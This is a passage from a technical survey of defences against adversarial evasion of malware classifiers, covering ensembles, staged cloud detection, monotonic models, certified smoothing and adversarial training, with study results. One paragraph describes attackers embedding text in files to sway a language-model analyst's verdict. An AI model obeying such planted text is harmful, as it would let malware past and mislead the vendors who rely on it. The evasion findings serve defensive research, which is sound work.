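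Changing the features can have a much larger effect. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a file according to the most similar files in its training data. Every altered malicious file evaded the classifier when it used the standard EMBER features, but it withstood 93.5% of the attacks when it used features the researchers had picked by hand. The large EMBER set gives a model more information but also contains more fragile features for an attacker to exploit. The hand-picked features made the classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary files.

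Training models to disagree is less promising for malware classifiers. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes a method that encourages the members of an ensemble to differ in the answers they rank below first place. This makes their outputs more varied but doesn't change the features they use. The method also suits tasks with many possible answers, such as naming the object in a photograph. A malware classifier usually chooses between two answers, so models that agree on the first must also agree on the second.

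A vendor may also need different models for different kinds of attack. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studied detectors that keep adjusting to new malware and found no single defence that protected them against both attacks on feature values and attacks that altered real programs. It proposes training one model against each kind of attack and blocking any file that either model flags. An attacker should then have to evade both models at once, but the proposal is untested and could raise false alarms and computing costs.

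### What voting achieved in two earlier tests

*Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (Stokes, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports a Microsoft test of majority voting among neural networks. The networks used 50,000 yes-or-no features drawn from logs of what programs did in an emulator. The data covered almost 2.4 million files. The simulated attacker knew all the parameters of every network and changed one feature at a time, either removing a sign of malware or adding a sign of harmless software.

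After 20 changes, the best attack on the weakest single network succeeded on between 25% and 30% of samples. An ensemble of three networks kept every attack to 12% or less, and an ensemble of five to 10% or less. Voting did better than the two other defences in the study, one of which was distillation, and barely affected accuracy on ordinary files. However, a single network with three or four layers also kept attacks to 12% or less, so some of the protection didn't require an ensemble.

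The networks all used the same features, which may have limited how much voting helped. In a revised version of the study, Stokes and colleagues concluded that the ensemble did no more than slow an attacker who could compute which features mattered most. The ensemble also needed more computing power. The researchers changed feature values and assumed that an attacker could rewrite the malware to match, so the experiment doesn't show how many working programs would have evaded the ensemble.

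Microsoft ran a competition in 2020 that used real programs. Each defending team built a detector that caught at least 90% of ordinary malware, wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless files and returned a verdict within five seconds. Five attackers, who could see only these verdicts, then altered 50 malicious programs to try to get them past the detectors. The organisers checked that the altered programs still behaved as before.

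Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), in *Against All Odds*, describe the winning detector, PEberus, which called a file malicious if any of its components did. The components were:

- four decision-tree models that read different versions of the EMBER features, all without the header fields that attackers can easily change
- a monotonic model, included because added content can't lower its score
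- signatures for well-known malware families
- three manipulation checks, which looked for data in spaces that are normally empty, an unusually large amount of data after the end of the program, and duplicate sections
- a history of files already classified as malicious, used to flag new files that closely resembled them

PEberus missed 23% of the altered programs that still worked, the runner-up missed 58%, and the organisers' own detector missed 94%. These percentages cover only files that evaded at least one of the three detectors, so they are better for ranking the detectors than for estimating how often an attack would succeed.

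Adding content from harmless programs never worked against PEberus, although it is effective against a single model that reads EMBER features. One team still got all 50 programs past PEberus, with only 741 queries, by encrypting the malicious content. Every component of PEberus examined files without running them, so none could detect what the encryption hid. The components were varied enough to stop several attacks, but they all shared this weakness. Quiring and colleagues suggested adding a detector that runs the file, though it might have been difficult to do this within the five-second limit.

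### A test of a complete three-stage system

Ponte and colleagues built a system that included such a detector and attacked it as a whole. The first stage used 236 public signatures, after the team discarded every signature that flagged a harmless training file. It also had a list of 2,648 known Windows files that it could clear immediately. The second stage was a static model made of decision trees, which read EMBER features. The third was a neural network that read reports of the program's behaviour in an emulator.

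The team compared 37 versions of the system. In the unfiltered version, every file that the first two stages neither recognised nor blocked went on to the emulator. The other 36 also let the static model clear files. They combined three designs with 12 margins, from 0.0001 to about 0.037. A wider margin let the static model decide more files on its own. The team set each version's final threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless files.

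| Design | Can the static model clear a file? | Training data | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | No | All files for both models | Most robust against almost every attacker |
| Filtered at use | Yes | All files for both models | Next best, with middle margins |
| Static model trained on less | Yes | Static model: only files the signatures didn't settle | Next best, with middle margins |
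| Both models trained on less | Yes | Each model: only files the earlier stages didn't settle | Least robust |

Four simulated attackers knew different amounts about the system. The first knew nothing and used a public model as a surrogate. The second used the same surrogate but also had the system's signatures. The third had the system's real static model but not its signatures, and the fourth had both. None knew the thresholds or the behaviour model. Each attacker altered the same 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven families, by adding content that never runs. The attackers refined the files against the models and signatures they had, then tested them on the complete system.

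### The worst-case detection rate

An attacker who has several ways to alter a file needs only one of them to work. Ponte and colleagues therefore measured the worst-case detection rate, which is the share of malicious files that the system detects in every altered version. Let *d*(*i*, *a*) be 1 if the system flags the version of file *i* made by attack *a*, and 0 if it doesn't. For *N* files, the rate is

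(1/*N*) Σᵢ minₐ *d*(*i*, *a*)

Suppose three attacks each alter the same ten files, and each gets one file past the detector. The detection rate against each attack alone is 90%. If each attack gets a different file through, the worst-case rate across all three attacks is 70%.

The measure is sensible for comparing defences, because an average can hide the fact that different attacks succeed on different files. However, it overstates an attacker's chance of success on a single attempt, since it assumes the attacker picks the right version each time. A real attacker might have to try several, and each failure would give a cloud vendor a sample to study. A stronger attack than those tested could also push the rate lower.

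### Where the system stopped attacks and where it failed

The unfiltered version was the most robust, but it averaged at least four seconds per file, about ten times as long as most of the others. Emulation alone took about eight seconds, and nearly every harmless file had to go through it. Only about half the test files were harmless, whereas nearly all of a customer's files are, so the average in practice could be closer to eight seconds unless a list of known files cleared most of them first. That would still fit within Defender's default 10-second block, but with little time to spare.

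Signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks on the unfiltered version when the attacker didn't know them, and about 25% when the attacker did. That is a surprisingly large contribution from the oldest technique in the system, which correctly classified only about 13% of ordinary test files. Signatures may have done well partly because the content attackers borrowed from other programs to disguise their files sometimes triggered one. Attackers who had the signatures avoided such content.

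The 75% figure probably overstates how well signatures work against new malware. Ponte and colleagues collected the signatures in April 2025, but the malware in the test dated from April 2022, so analysts had had three years to write rules for it. Signatures are also hard to keep secret, because many products store them on the customer's machine. A cloud vendor could keep some of them only on its servers, so an attacker would have to discover them through repeated scans.

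Letting the static model clear files meant that attackers could bypass the behaviour model by fooling the static one, and this was easiest with the widest margin. The version that trained fastest used this margin and still detected about 96% of ordinary malware, so a vendor that looked only at training speed and accuracy on ordinary files might well have chosen it. Staged upload has the same weakness.

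Among the versions with both models trained on all the data, robustness was highest with margins of about 0.003 to 0.005, not with the narrowest margins. Narrower margins probably did worse because the margin also controls blocking. With a margin of 0.0001, the static model can block only files that score at least 0.9999, so a file scoring 0.99 goes to the less accurate behaviour model, which may let it through. A vendor could avoid this by setting the two thresholds separately, so that the static model blocks files readily but rarely clears them.

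The behaviour model added little protection, and only when the team trained it on all 67,611 available reports. In the fastest version, it was trained on just 3,373 reports and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The content the attackers added never ran, so it didn't change how the malware behaved, and the emulator should have recorded much the same behaviour as before. This suggests that the model was weak at detecting malware in general, not that the attackers had succeeded in evading it. A better sandbox or a more accurate behaviour model might give much more protection.

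Attacks also slowed the system down even when they failed. The altered files were larger, so feature extraction took longer, and more of them reached the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could exploit this to overload the last stage.

They recommend the unfiltered version for vendors that can tolerate a delay of several seconds. For vendors that need fast verdicts but have plenty of computing power for training, they recommend training both models on all the data and using a margin of about 0.003. Training on less data saves a lot of time, because emulating the full training set takes more than 100 hours. With the same middle margin, training both models on less data reduced detection under attack by less than 10% on average compared with the unfiltered version.

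All the attacks targeted static analysis, because the team found no stable, public tools for attacking behaviour models. The results therefore probably overstate the system's robustness against attackers who can also disguise behaviour. The attackers also never used the complete system's answers to improve their files. Ponte and colleagues argue that this strengthens their comparison between versions, since a more capable attacker would do at least as well against any of them. But such an attacker might gain more against some versions than others, which could change their ranking.

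The team also left out files that the emulator couldn't process. A real product has to give a verdict on those too. Blocking them would raise false alarms, but clearing them would let through any malware that makes the emulator fail.

### Checking whether a score is stable

A manipulation check can examine the model's behaviour instead of the file's structure. Kaspersky tested one based on dropout, a technique that randomly sets some of a neural network's internal values to zero. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to stop the network from relying too heavily on a few signals. For the check, Kaspersky left it on and scored each file several times. The scores varied more between runs for altered malware than for the original files.

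If a file receives scores *f*₁ to *f*ₖ with mean *f̄*, their standard deviation is

*s* = √[((*f*₁ − *f̄*)² + … + (*f*ₖ − *f̄*)²) / *k*]

The check flags the file if *s* is above a chosen limit. For example, scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.09 have a standard deviation of about 0.01, while scores of 0.05, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.60 have a standard deviation of about 0.23. Both files would pass as harmless at a threshold of 0.80, but the second looks suspicious. One plausible explanation for the variation is that a disguise depends on a particular combination of internal signals, which dropout breaks in some runs.

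At one limit, the check caught about 50% of the evasive samples and flagged about 10% of unaltered malware. Catching half of the evasive files in the white-box test would have raised detection from about 7% of malicious files to about 33%.

The files behind the 10% figure were unaltered but malicious, so blocking them would have been correct and the figure isn't a false-positive rate. Kaspersky didn't report how often the check flags harmless files, which a vendor needs to know. If the check wrongly flagged even 0.1% of harmless files, it would add 100 false alarms for every one that the network's strict limit allows.

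A vendor could reduce the damage by running files with unstable scores in a sandbox instead of blocking them. A false alarm would then add analysis time but wouldn't block legitimate software. In staged systems, a file with a low but unstable score would also no longer leave the pipeline early. An attacker who knew about the check could look for changes that keep the score both low and stable, and Kaspersky's results don't show how difficult that would be.

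Disagreement between separate models can also be a sign of evasion. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* cites earlier work by Smutz and Stavrou, who used the diversity within an ensemble to detect evasion attempts. A file that the models disagree on may deserve a closer look even if most of them classify it as harmless.

### Language models as analysts

Kaspersky sends files that its automatic systems can't classify to human analysts. Microsoft is developing a language-model system, Project Ire, to do some of this work. It uses sandboxes, decompilers, which turn machine code into more readable code, and other tools. It examines a program function by function, records the evidence for each conclusion and gives a verdict. A separate tool then checks the claims in its report against that evidence.

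Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports two tests of its AI agent. The easier test used Windows drivers, some of them known to be malicious. The harder test used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated systems could classify and that were awaiting expert review. Axios' *Microsoft unveils AI agent that can autonomously detect malware* (2025) adds that Google had begun previewing a similar agent that year.

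Two recent studies measured how well general-purpose language models detect malware. In *TRIAGE-CPG*, Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026) had eight models read a small part of the code of 600 Windows programs and clear, flag or escalate each one. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) gave six models a summary of each file's contents, such as its headers, imported functions and text, and asked for a verdict.

| Test | Malicious files caught | Harmless files not cleared |
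|---|---|---|
| Project Ire, Windows drivers | 83% | 2% flagged |
| Project Ire, nearly 4,000 hard files | 26% | 4% flagged |
| Sava and colleagues, best of eight models | 65% flagged, 12% escalated | 6% flagged or escalated |
| Choi, range across six models, Windows programs | 76.7–99.3% flagged or marked suspicious | 0.3–18.5% flagged or marked suspicious |

The test on hard files is the best guide to how Project Ire would perform as a later check, because those are the files such a check would receive. Microsoft's percentages imply that about 2,200 of them were malicious, and that Project Ire found nearly 600 of these and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless files. That could save analysts a good deal of work, but it missed three quarters of the malware. The figures date from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

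Project Ire doesn't yet appear to be a routine part of Defender. Microsoft's project page, *Project Ire*, says it "will ship as Binary Analyzer" inside the Defender organisation. However, it has already contributed to at least one detection. Its report on a sample from an advanced hacking group was strong enough to justify automatic blocking, and Defender now blocks that sample.

The best model in Choi's study caught 96.7% of malicious Windows programs and wrongly flagged only one of 297 harmless ones, but the test files were unusually easy to tell apart. A simple classifier that used only five basic facts about each file, including its size and the type of processor it was built for, did slightly better than the language models' average. The 297 harmless files are also too few to show whether a model meets a limit of one false alarm per 100,000.

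Sava and colleagues found that the balance between missed malware and false alarms depended largely on the model. Some models cleared most harmless files but rarely labeled anything malicious, while others flagged or escalated far more files, both harmless and malicious. Even the best model cleared 23% of the malware. It read about 40 functions per program, out of an average of about 1,000, so it could easily have missed malicious code elsewhere. The test also left out files on which antivirus products disagreed, which are the ones most likely to need a second opinion.

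Reading even 40 functions takes dozens of calls to a language model, so this kind of analysis is practical only for a small share of files. It therefore has to run late in a staged system, where it can't correct an earlier stage that confidently cleared a malicious file.

Language models also give attackers a new target. Much of their input comes from the suspicious file, and an attacker could write some of that text to influence the verdict. Choi's prompts mark such text as untrusted and tell the model not to follow instructions in it, but this may not always work. A vendor can limit the harm by letting the language model escalate or block a file but never clear one that another detector has flagged.

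## Can a classifier be built so that added harmless content never lowers its score?

Kaspersky's network gave malware a lower score when the attack added text typical of harmless programs. In a monotonic classifier, added content can't have this effect. Let *f*(*x*) be the malware score for a feature vector *x*. The classifier is monotonic if, for any two vectors *x* and *x′*,

*xᵢ* ≤ *x′ᵢ* for every feature *i* ⟹ *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x′*)

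An attacker who can only raise feature values therefore can't lower the score, however much they add and however well they know the model. If the classifier flagged the original file, it will also flag every variant made this way.

This definition concerns feature values, but attackers change files, so *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* adds a condition on the features. If the attacker's available changes can turn a file *z* into *z′*, every feature of *z′* must be at least as large as the same feature of *z*. When both the definition and this condition are met, no series of those changes can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one. The condition on the features is usually harder to meet.

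### An example with three features

Suppose a classifier uses three yes-or-no features: whether a program records keystrokes, whether it deletes backups, and whether it contains text from a popular game. An ordinary linear model might learn the weights 3, 2 and −4, where the last is negative because game text is much more common in harmless programs. A monotonic model can't use a negative weight, so its third weight is 0. Both models flag a program that scores 2 or more.

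| File | Features | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| The same malware with game text added | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| A harmless game tool that records keystrokes and deletes old backups | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 5 |

The added text gets the malware past the ordinary model but not the monotonic one. The monotonic model also flags the harmless tool, though. The disguised malware and the tool have identical features, so no classifier that uses only these three features could tell them apart. To stop flagging the tool, the vendor would have to raise the monotonic model's threshold above 5, and the model would then miss the malware too.

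### How to build a monotonic model

Added content can't lower a linear model's score if none of the model's weights are negative. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) enforced this in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. Harmless features then have no effect on a new file's score, but they still influence training because they help determine how much malicious evidence it takes to flag a file.

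The same method works for a neural network whose layers have the form

*h*ₙ = σ(*W*ₙ*h*ₙ₋₁ + *b*ₙ)

where *h*ₙ is the output of layer *n*, *W*ₙ its weights, *b*ₙ a constant and σ an activation function. If no weight is negative and σ never decreases, raising an input can't lower any output of that layer. The next layer then receives inputs that are the same or higher, and so on up to the final score. Common activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid meet this condition.

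When a decision tree splits on a feature, the training software doesn't let the branch for higher values give a lower score than the branch for lower values. It passes limits on the scores down the tree so that later splits can't undo this ordering. A sum of monotonic trees is also monotonic.

The guarantee can easily fail in a network that reads raw bytes. Fleshman and colleagues applied their method to MalConv, a well-known network of this kind, and attacked it by adding content to 1,000 malicious files. Of these files, 95.4% evaded the ordinary network and only 0.6% evaded the restricted one, but the guarantee should have kept the second figure at zero. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a padding symbol, and in the trained network this padding slightly raised a file's score. The added content replaced some of the padding and so lowered the score a little. As a simple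 fix, Fleshman and colleagues suggested preventing the padding from affecting the score.

*Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) reports a more basic problem. MalConv first converts each byte into eight numbers from a learned table, and a higher byte value doesn't represent a larger amount of anything. Non-negative weights in the later layers therefore don't make the network monotonic with respect to the file. Of 2,000 altered programs, 99.92% evaded the restricted MalConv. All 2,000 came from one program's source code, so this isn't a general evasion rate, but the result shows that the network had no guarantee against added content.

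### The Berkeley classifier

The work that led to Microsoft's models came from the University of California, Berkeley. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues used data on 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. The features described the files and their behaviour in a sandbox.

The team asked of each feature whether an attacker could easily switch it on, switch it off, or both. It dropped the features that attackers could easily change in either direction, such as the internet addresses that a program contacts. This left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features. It redesigned some of the others:

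- It turned counts into yes-or-no features, such as whether a program opened at least 32 files. An attacker can make a program open more files but may not be able to make it open fewer.
- It replaced separate features for each packing tool with one that recorded whether the program was packed at all, because switching tools is easy.
- It reversed the features for digital signatures, so that each had the value 1 if a particular trusted company had *not* signed the program. Attackers can remove a signature but can't easily obtain one from Microsoft, for example.

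The reversed features let a monotonic classifier use evidence that a file is harmless, provided attackers can't fake that evidence. The team counted a company as trusted only if it had signed at least 100 harmless programs in the training data and no malicious ones, and then checked the list by hand.

For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained decision trees on scans from before that date and tested them on the next 40,000 scans. They also tried a combined classifier, which flagged a file if either the ordinary or the monotonic model did. The table shows averages over the five dates.

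| Classifier | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Malware covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 74.6% | 0.9% | None |
| Monotonic, selected features | 61.9% | 1.0% | 61.9% |
| Combined | 75.2% | 1.0% | 56.0% |

The monotonic model on its own lost about 13 percentage points of detection, which Incer and colleagues call the cost of security. The combined classifier avoided this loss. To keep its total false-positive rate at 1%, the team made the monotonic part stricter, so the guarantee covered 56% of malware instead of 62%. The combined classifier detected another 19% of malware, but an attacker could still disguise those samples. For most vendors, the combined classifier would be a better choice than replacing the ordinary model with a monotonic one.

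The guarantee depends on the team's judgement about which changes are easy for an attacker. For example, the team assumed that removing an imported function is hard, but a skilled programmer may find another way to do the same job. The team also reported no results for the much stricter false-positive limits that commercial products need.

Monotonic models also become outdated. The monotonic model trained on data up to March 2013 detected 57% of malware at first but only 44% in the test set from June 2014, while its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary model's detection rate fell from 68% to 47%.

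Fleshman and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy, though they didn't hold the false-positive rate constant. Making MalConv monotonic lowered its accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4%, mostly because it missed more malware. A simpler model based on short byte sequences fell from 95.5% to 91.1%. Adding 41 harmless sequences was enough to get every file past the ordinary version of the simpler model, but the same attack never worked against the monotonic version.

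### How Microsoft uses monotonic models

Microsoft added monotonic models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018, a few months after the Berkeley study. By mid-2019 it had three, each meant for a different kind of attack. Microsoft acknowledges that the monotonic models detect less malware overall than its unrestricted ones, so it runs both and combines the results, as the Berkeley team had done in a simpler way. One monotonic model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model blocked.

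Microsoft's main example is LockerGoga, a ransomware family that appeared in early 2019 and that attackers used against industrial companies. The attackers signed one version with a certificate from a trusted authority. A valid signature is normally good evidence that a program is harmless, but criminals can sometimes get a certificate by posing as a real business. An ordinary model might classify LockerGoga as harmless because of its signature. Microsoft's monotonic models don't use signatures, so they score the file only on its malicious features.

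The Berkeley team's signature features would probably have resisted this trick too, because a business that criminals impersonate is unlikely to be on a checked list of companies that have each signed at least 100 harmless programs. A certificate stolen from a listed company would be more dangerous, because it would break the assumption that attackers can't fake such a company's signature.

Microsoft also credited monotonic models with protecting Defender against the kind of added text that had just fooled Cylance's product. That protection follows from the models' design. The figure of 200,000 devices shows that the model found malware the others missed, but not how much of that malware attackers had deliberately disguised. Microsoft didn't publish the models' detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate.

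### What the guarantee misses

The guarantee doesn't cover malicious features that an attacker removes or hides. For example, encryption got malware past PEberus even though PEberus included a monotonic model.

Fleshman and colleagues leave this problem to dynamic analysis, where the same principle can apply. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes models that read a log of a program's behaviour, where each new line can only raise the probability that the program is malicious. A product could then block the program as soon as the score crossed the threshold, since later harmless activity couldn't lower the score. This wouldn't help with malware that recognises the sandbox and does nothing harmful there.

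Averages and ratios can fall even when the attacker removes nothing. If 20 of a file's 100 strings are suspicious, adding 300 harmless strings cuts the suspicious share from 20% to 5%. A model that treats a high share as a sign of malware will then lower the file's score, even if the model is monotonic in that share. Quiring and colleagues avoided this in PEberus's monotonic model by using absolute counts.

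Averaging inside a model can also let added harmless content lower its score. Kargarnovin and colleagues built a monotonic network that reads which system functions and strings each part of a program uses. It flagged all 2,000 of their altered programs, and the monotonic restriction lowered its accuracy on ordinary files only from 97.4% to 96.4%. But the network averages its results over all the functions in the program. The guarantee they claim therefore holds for code added inside existing functions, but not for new functions, which could lower the average if they have few suspicious features.

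Taking the maximum instead of the average prevents added harmless content from lowering the score. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes this approach in MalSets, an Android malware detector. MalSets converts each of an app's features into a list of numbers and, for each position in the list, keeps only the largest number that any feature produced. If three features give 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 at some position, the result is 0.9, and a thousand more harmless features can't reduce it. A monotonic network, whose output never falls when an input rises, then turns these maximums into a score.

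Only the last stage has to be monotonic, so MalSets can process each feature more flexibly than a network whose weights are all non-negative. It can also process text that wasn't in its training data, which matters because 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period didn't appear in the training year. Herzog and colleagues tested it on a collection of almost 225,000 apps. None of the five families of attack they tried evaded it, and the team reports that it performed about as well as the best ordinary detectors on unaltered apps. All the attacks added content, since the team left removal and obfuscation out of scope. The method would cover only part of a typical Windows feature vector, which also includes byte statistics and header values.

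### Learning which features an attacker can lower

A vendor can choose suitable features by hand, as the Berkeley team did, or learn them from examples of attacks. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* tests both methods.

For the first approach, the researchers picked 40 features that are hard to lower without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. A monotonic classifier that reads only these features has a guarantee that holds only against attackers who lack the source code. Those attackers may include criminals who rent malware, but not the people who write it.

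The second approach, ERDALT, first applies a linear function *L* that combines the original features into new ones, then feeds these to a monotonic neural network. Suppose an attacker can replace one system function with another that does the same job. The count of the first function falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1, so the change in the features is δ = (−1, +1). This could fool a monotonic model that relied on the first count. But if *L* adds the two counts, the replacement has no effect.

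ERDALT learns such combinations by training *L* so that *L*(δ) has no negative entries for any change δ in a set of example attacks. Because *L* is linear, this also covers any sequence of those changes:

*L*(*x* + δ₁ + … + δₖ) − *L*(*x*) = *L*(δ₁) + … + *L*(δₖ) ≥ 0

The new features therefore can't decrease, and neither can the score. The proof assumes a finite number of possible changes, each with the same effect on every program and all known to the vendor during training. Real attackers won't keep to these conditions, so the researchers describe ERDALT as empirically robust, not certified.

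They also prove that any robust detector can be split into a feature-processing step and a monotonic step. This result has limited use because the first step could simply compute the robust detector's own score, and the proof gives no method for finding a robust detector.

The researchers ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had detected. The last column of the table shows the share of these files that the model still detected under every attack. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen malicious file a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Adversarial training means training on evasive samples with their correct labels. Feature selection means keeping only the features whose values the example attacks never lowered.

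| Features and protection | Model | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, none | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER, monotonic only | Neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| EMBER, linear step only | Neural network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| EMBER, ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| EMBER, ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |
| EMBER, adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | about 95% |
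| EMBER, feature selection | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked, none | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| 40 hand-picked, monotonic | Decision trees | 76.2% | 100% (guaranteed) |

Making the network monotonic without changing its features made it easier to evade. EMBER includes byte statistics that fall when an attacker adds other content. Adding the linear step raised the share of files that withstood the attacks from 71.5% to 96.0%.

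Combining ERDALT with adversarial training stopped the remaining attacks, but the AUC fell from 93.0% to 85.5%, a large drop for protection against attacks on 4% of the files (eight out of 200). Feature selection with an ordinary random forest also stopped every attack and kept an AUC of 95.2%. On these results, a vendor would do better with this simpler method than with ERDALT. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since random forests did better than neural networks on these data even without protection.

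Withstanding every attack in a test is also much weaker than a guarantee. Each protection method learned from 1,033 evasive samples, and if these came from the same kinds of attack as the test, a new kind might succeed more often. The study doesn't report detection at a fixed false-positive rate. A model with a high AUC can still detect little malware when the vendor allows very few false alarms, so these figures can't be compared with the Berkeley results.

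CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* (2019) describes a looser alternative. During training, the company paired each file with a copy that had random text added at the end, and penalised the network for representing the two differently. The network detected more altered malware than an unprotected one, but a different addition could still lower its score. The experiment used public data and did not involve CrowdStrike's own product.

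### Guarantees against small changes of any kind

Monotonic classifiers can withstand unlimited additions but not removals. Other certified methods cover removals too, as long as the total change is small. Most of them use randomised smoothing, in which a model classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and the majority result becomes the verdict.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, make the copies by deleting bytes at random. Let *p* be the probability of deleting each byte, and μ the share of copies that the model calls malicious. If an attacker edits *r* bytes, the chance that all the edited bytes disappear from a copy is at least *p*ʳ, and such a copy could also have come from the original file. The edits can therefore lower μ by at most 1 − *p*ʳ, and the file keeps its malicious majority as long as

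μ − (1 − *p*ʳ) ≥ ½

With *p* = 0.995, a unanimous vote protects against edits of up to 138 bytes, and a 90% majority against edits of up to 101. The edits can insert, delete or replace bytes anywhere in the file. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the vendor has to estimate μ from a sample of about a thousand copies.

At this setting, the median file had a guarantee of 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of its size. Accuracy on ordinary files was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for an unprotected network. Deleting 99.9% of bytes raised the median guarantee to 688 bytes but reduced accuracy to 83.7%. On a second dataset, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% for a guarantee of only 22 bytes. Requiring fewer malicious votes to flag a file raised the median guarantee for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, with no further loss of accuracy on the first dataset.

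A few hundred bytes can matter, since Huang, Marchant and colleagues found that 83% of matches with one widely used set of signatures depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) points out that an attacker who adds whole sections to a program can easily exceed that. For changes beyond the certified size, Huang, Marchant and colleagues have only test results, in which their method was the hardest to evade for four of six published attacks.

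A related method, de-randomised smoothing, divides the file into fixed-size chunks, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. An attacker who can change only a few chunks can't overturn a large majority, and this guarantee doesn't depend on chance. It no longer applies if the attacker can add enough chunks to outvote the original ones. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) also couldn't set the certified models they tested to a 1% false-positive rate, because changing the models' outputs might have invalidated their certificates. That is a serious drawback for a vendor that has to control false alarms, although RS-Del allows adjustable thresholds.

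*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) measures the size of a change to a PDF file by how much it alters the document's tree of objects. It sets small limits on this size to avoid raising false positives too much. The resulting classifiers were also harder to evade for attackers who exceeded the limits.

Some certificates apply only to feature vectors. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) set random groups of features to zero, add noise to some of the others and take a vote. In their example, 90 malicious votes out of 100 give a certified distance of about 0.23 between feature vectors. Unless the vendor rescales the features, adding one byte to a file changes its size feature by 1, which exceeds that distance. The distance formula also comes from a proof for noise added to every feature, so it may not hold for this method. Their test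 on real rewritten programs doesn't show whether the method helps, because the unprotected classifier detected 99.80% of them and the protected one 99.86%.

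## How much does adversarial training protect a malware classifier?

Monotonic classifiers withstand added content and randomised smoothing withstands small changes, but attackers can alter files in other ways. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from evasive samples, can cover any change the vendor knows how to make, but unlike the other two defences, it comes with no guarantee. In most experiments, it protected well against the kind of attack used to generate the training samples and much less well, or not at all, against other kinds.

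### Training on the worst version of each file

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its mistakes on the training files. Adversarial training reduces its mistakes on the most misleading version of each file that an attacker could produce. In symbols, it looks for

minᵩ E[ max { *L*(*h*ᵩ(*x′*), *y*) : *x′* ∈ Δ(*x*) } ]

where *x* is a file's feature vector, *y* its correct label and *h*ᵩ the model with parameters φ. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label, and E is the average over the training data. Δ(*x*) is the set of altered versions that an attacker could make. The inner maximum picks the version that fools the model most, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on those versions.

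A common loss function is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. Suppose the model gives a malicious file a 0.90 probability of being malicious, and gives two altered versions of it 0.70 and 0.20. The losses are about 0.11, 0.36 and 1.61. Adversarial training uses the third file, which the model gets badly wrong, whereas ordinary training uses only the first, which leaves little to correct.

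The hardest decision is what to include in Δ(*x*). The size limits commonly used for photographs work poorly for malware, so Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, want Δ(*x*) to contain every change a real attacker could make and no others. Earlier work they cite found that training on unrealistic attacks can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks.

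### The training loop and what it costs

Nobody can check every version in Δ(*x*), so the vendor uses an attack to search for bad ones:

1. Train the classifier on ordinary files.
2. Attack it with malicious files from the training set and collect the altered versions.
3. Label these versions malicious and add them to the training set, next to the originals.
4. Retrain the classifier, then attack it again, because the new version has different weaknesses.
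5. When the attack rarely succeeds any more, run a fresh attack on files that played no part in the training.

The last step matters because evasive samples left over from the loop come from the attacker the model has just learned to resist, which makes them too easy a test. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore train a new attacker from scratch before reporting a result. A weak attack in step 2 is also a problem because it underestimates the inner maximum and leaves the worst versions out of the training set.

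Step 2 accounts for most of the computation. An attack on feature values needs only arithmetic, so a vendor can run it on every batch of training data. An attack on real files has to alter a program, keep it working and extract its features again after each attempt. If the model reads sandbox reports, the program also has to run each time.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimated that the full loop for a model of that kind would take about seven years on their equipment, with each program running for 150 seconds and each of 15 rounds involving between 50,000 and 200,000 changes. They edited the sandbox reports instead, under rules meant to allow only edits that a working program could cause, and finished in 45 hours on average. They point out that this gives the defender an advantage, because an attacker has to produce a working program, while the defender needs only the features that such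 a program would have. How well the shortcut works depends on how accurate the rules are.

*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) found that retraining a basic malware classifier on altered feature values did not protect it enough against attacks that changed real files. Retraining on altered files did work against such attacks within the same domain, such as Android apps.

### Why random changes don't replace an attack

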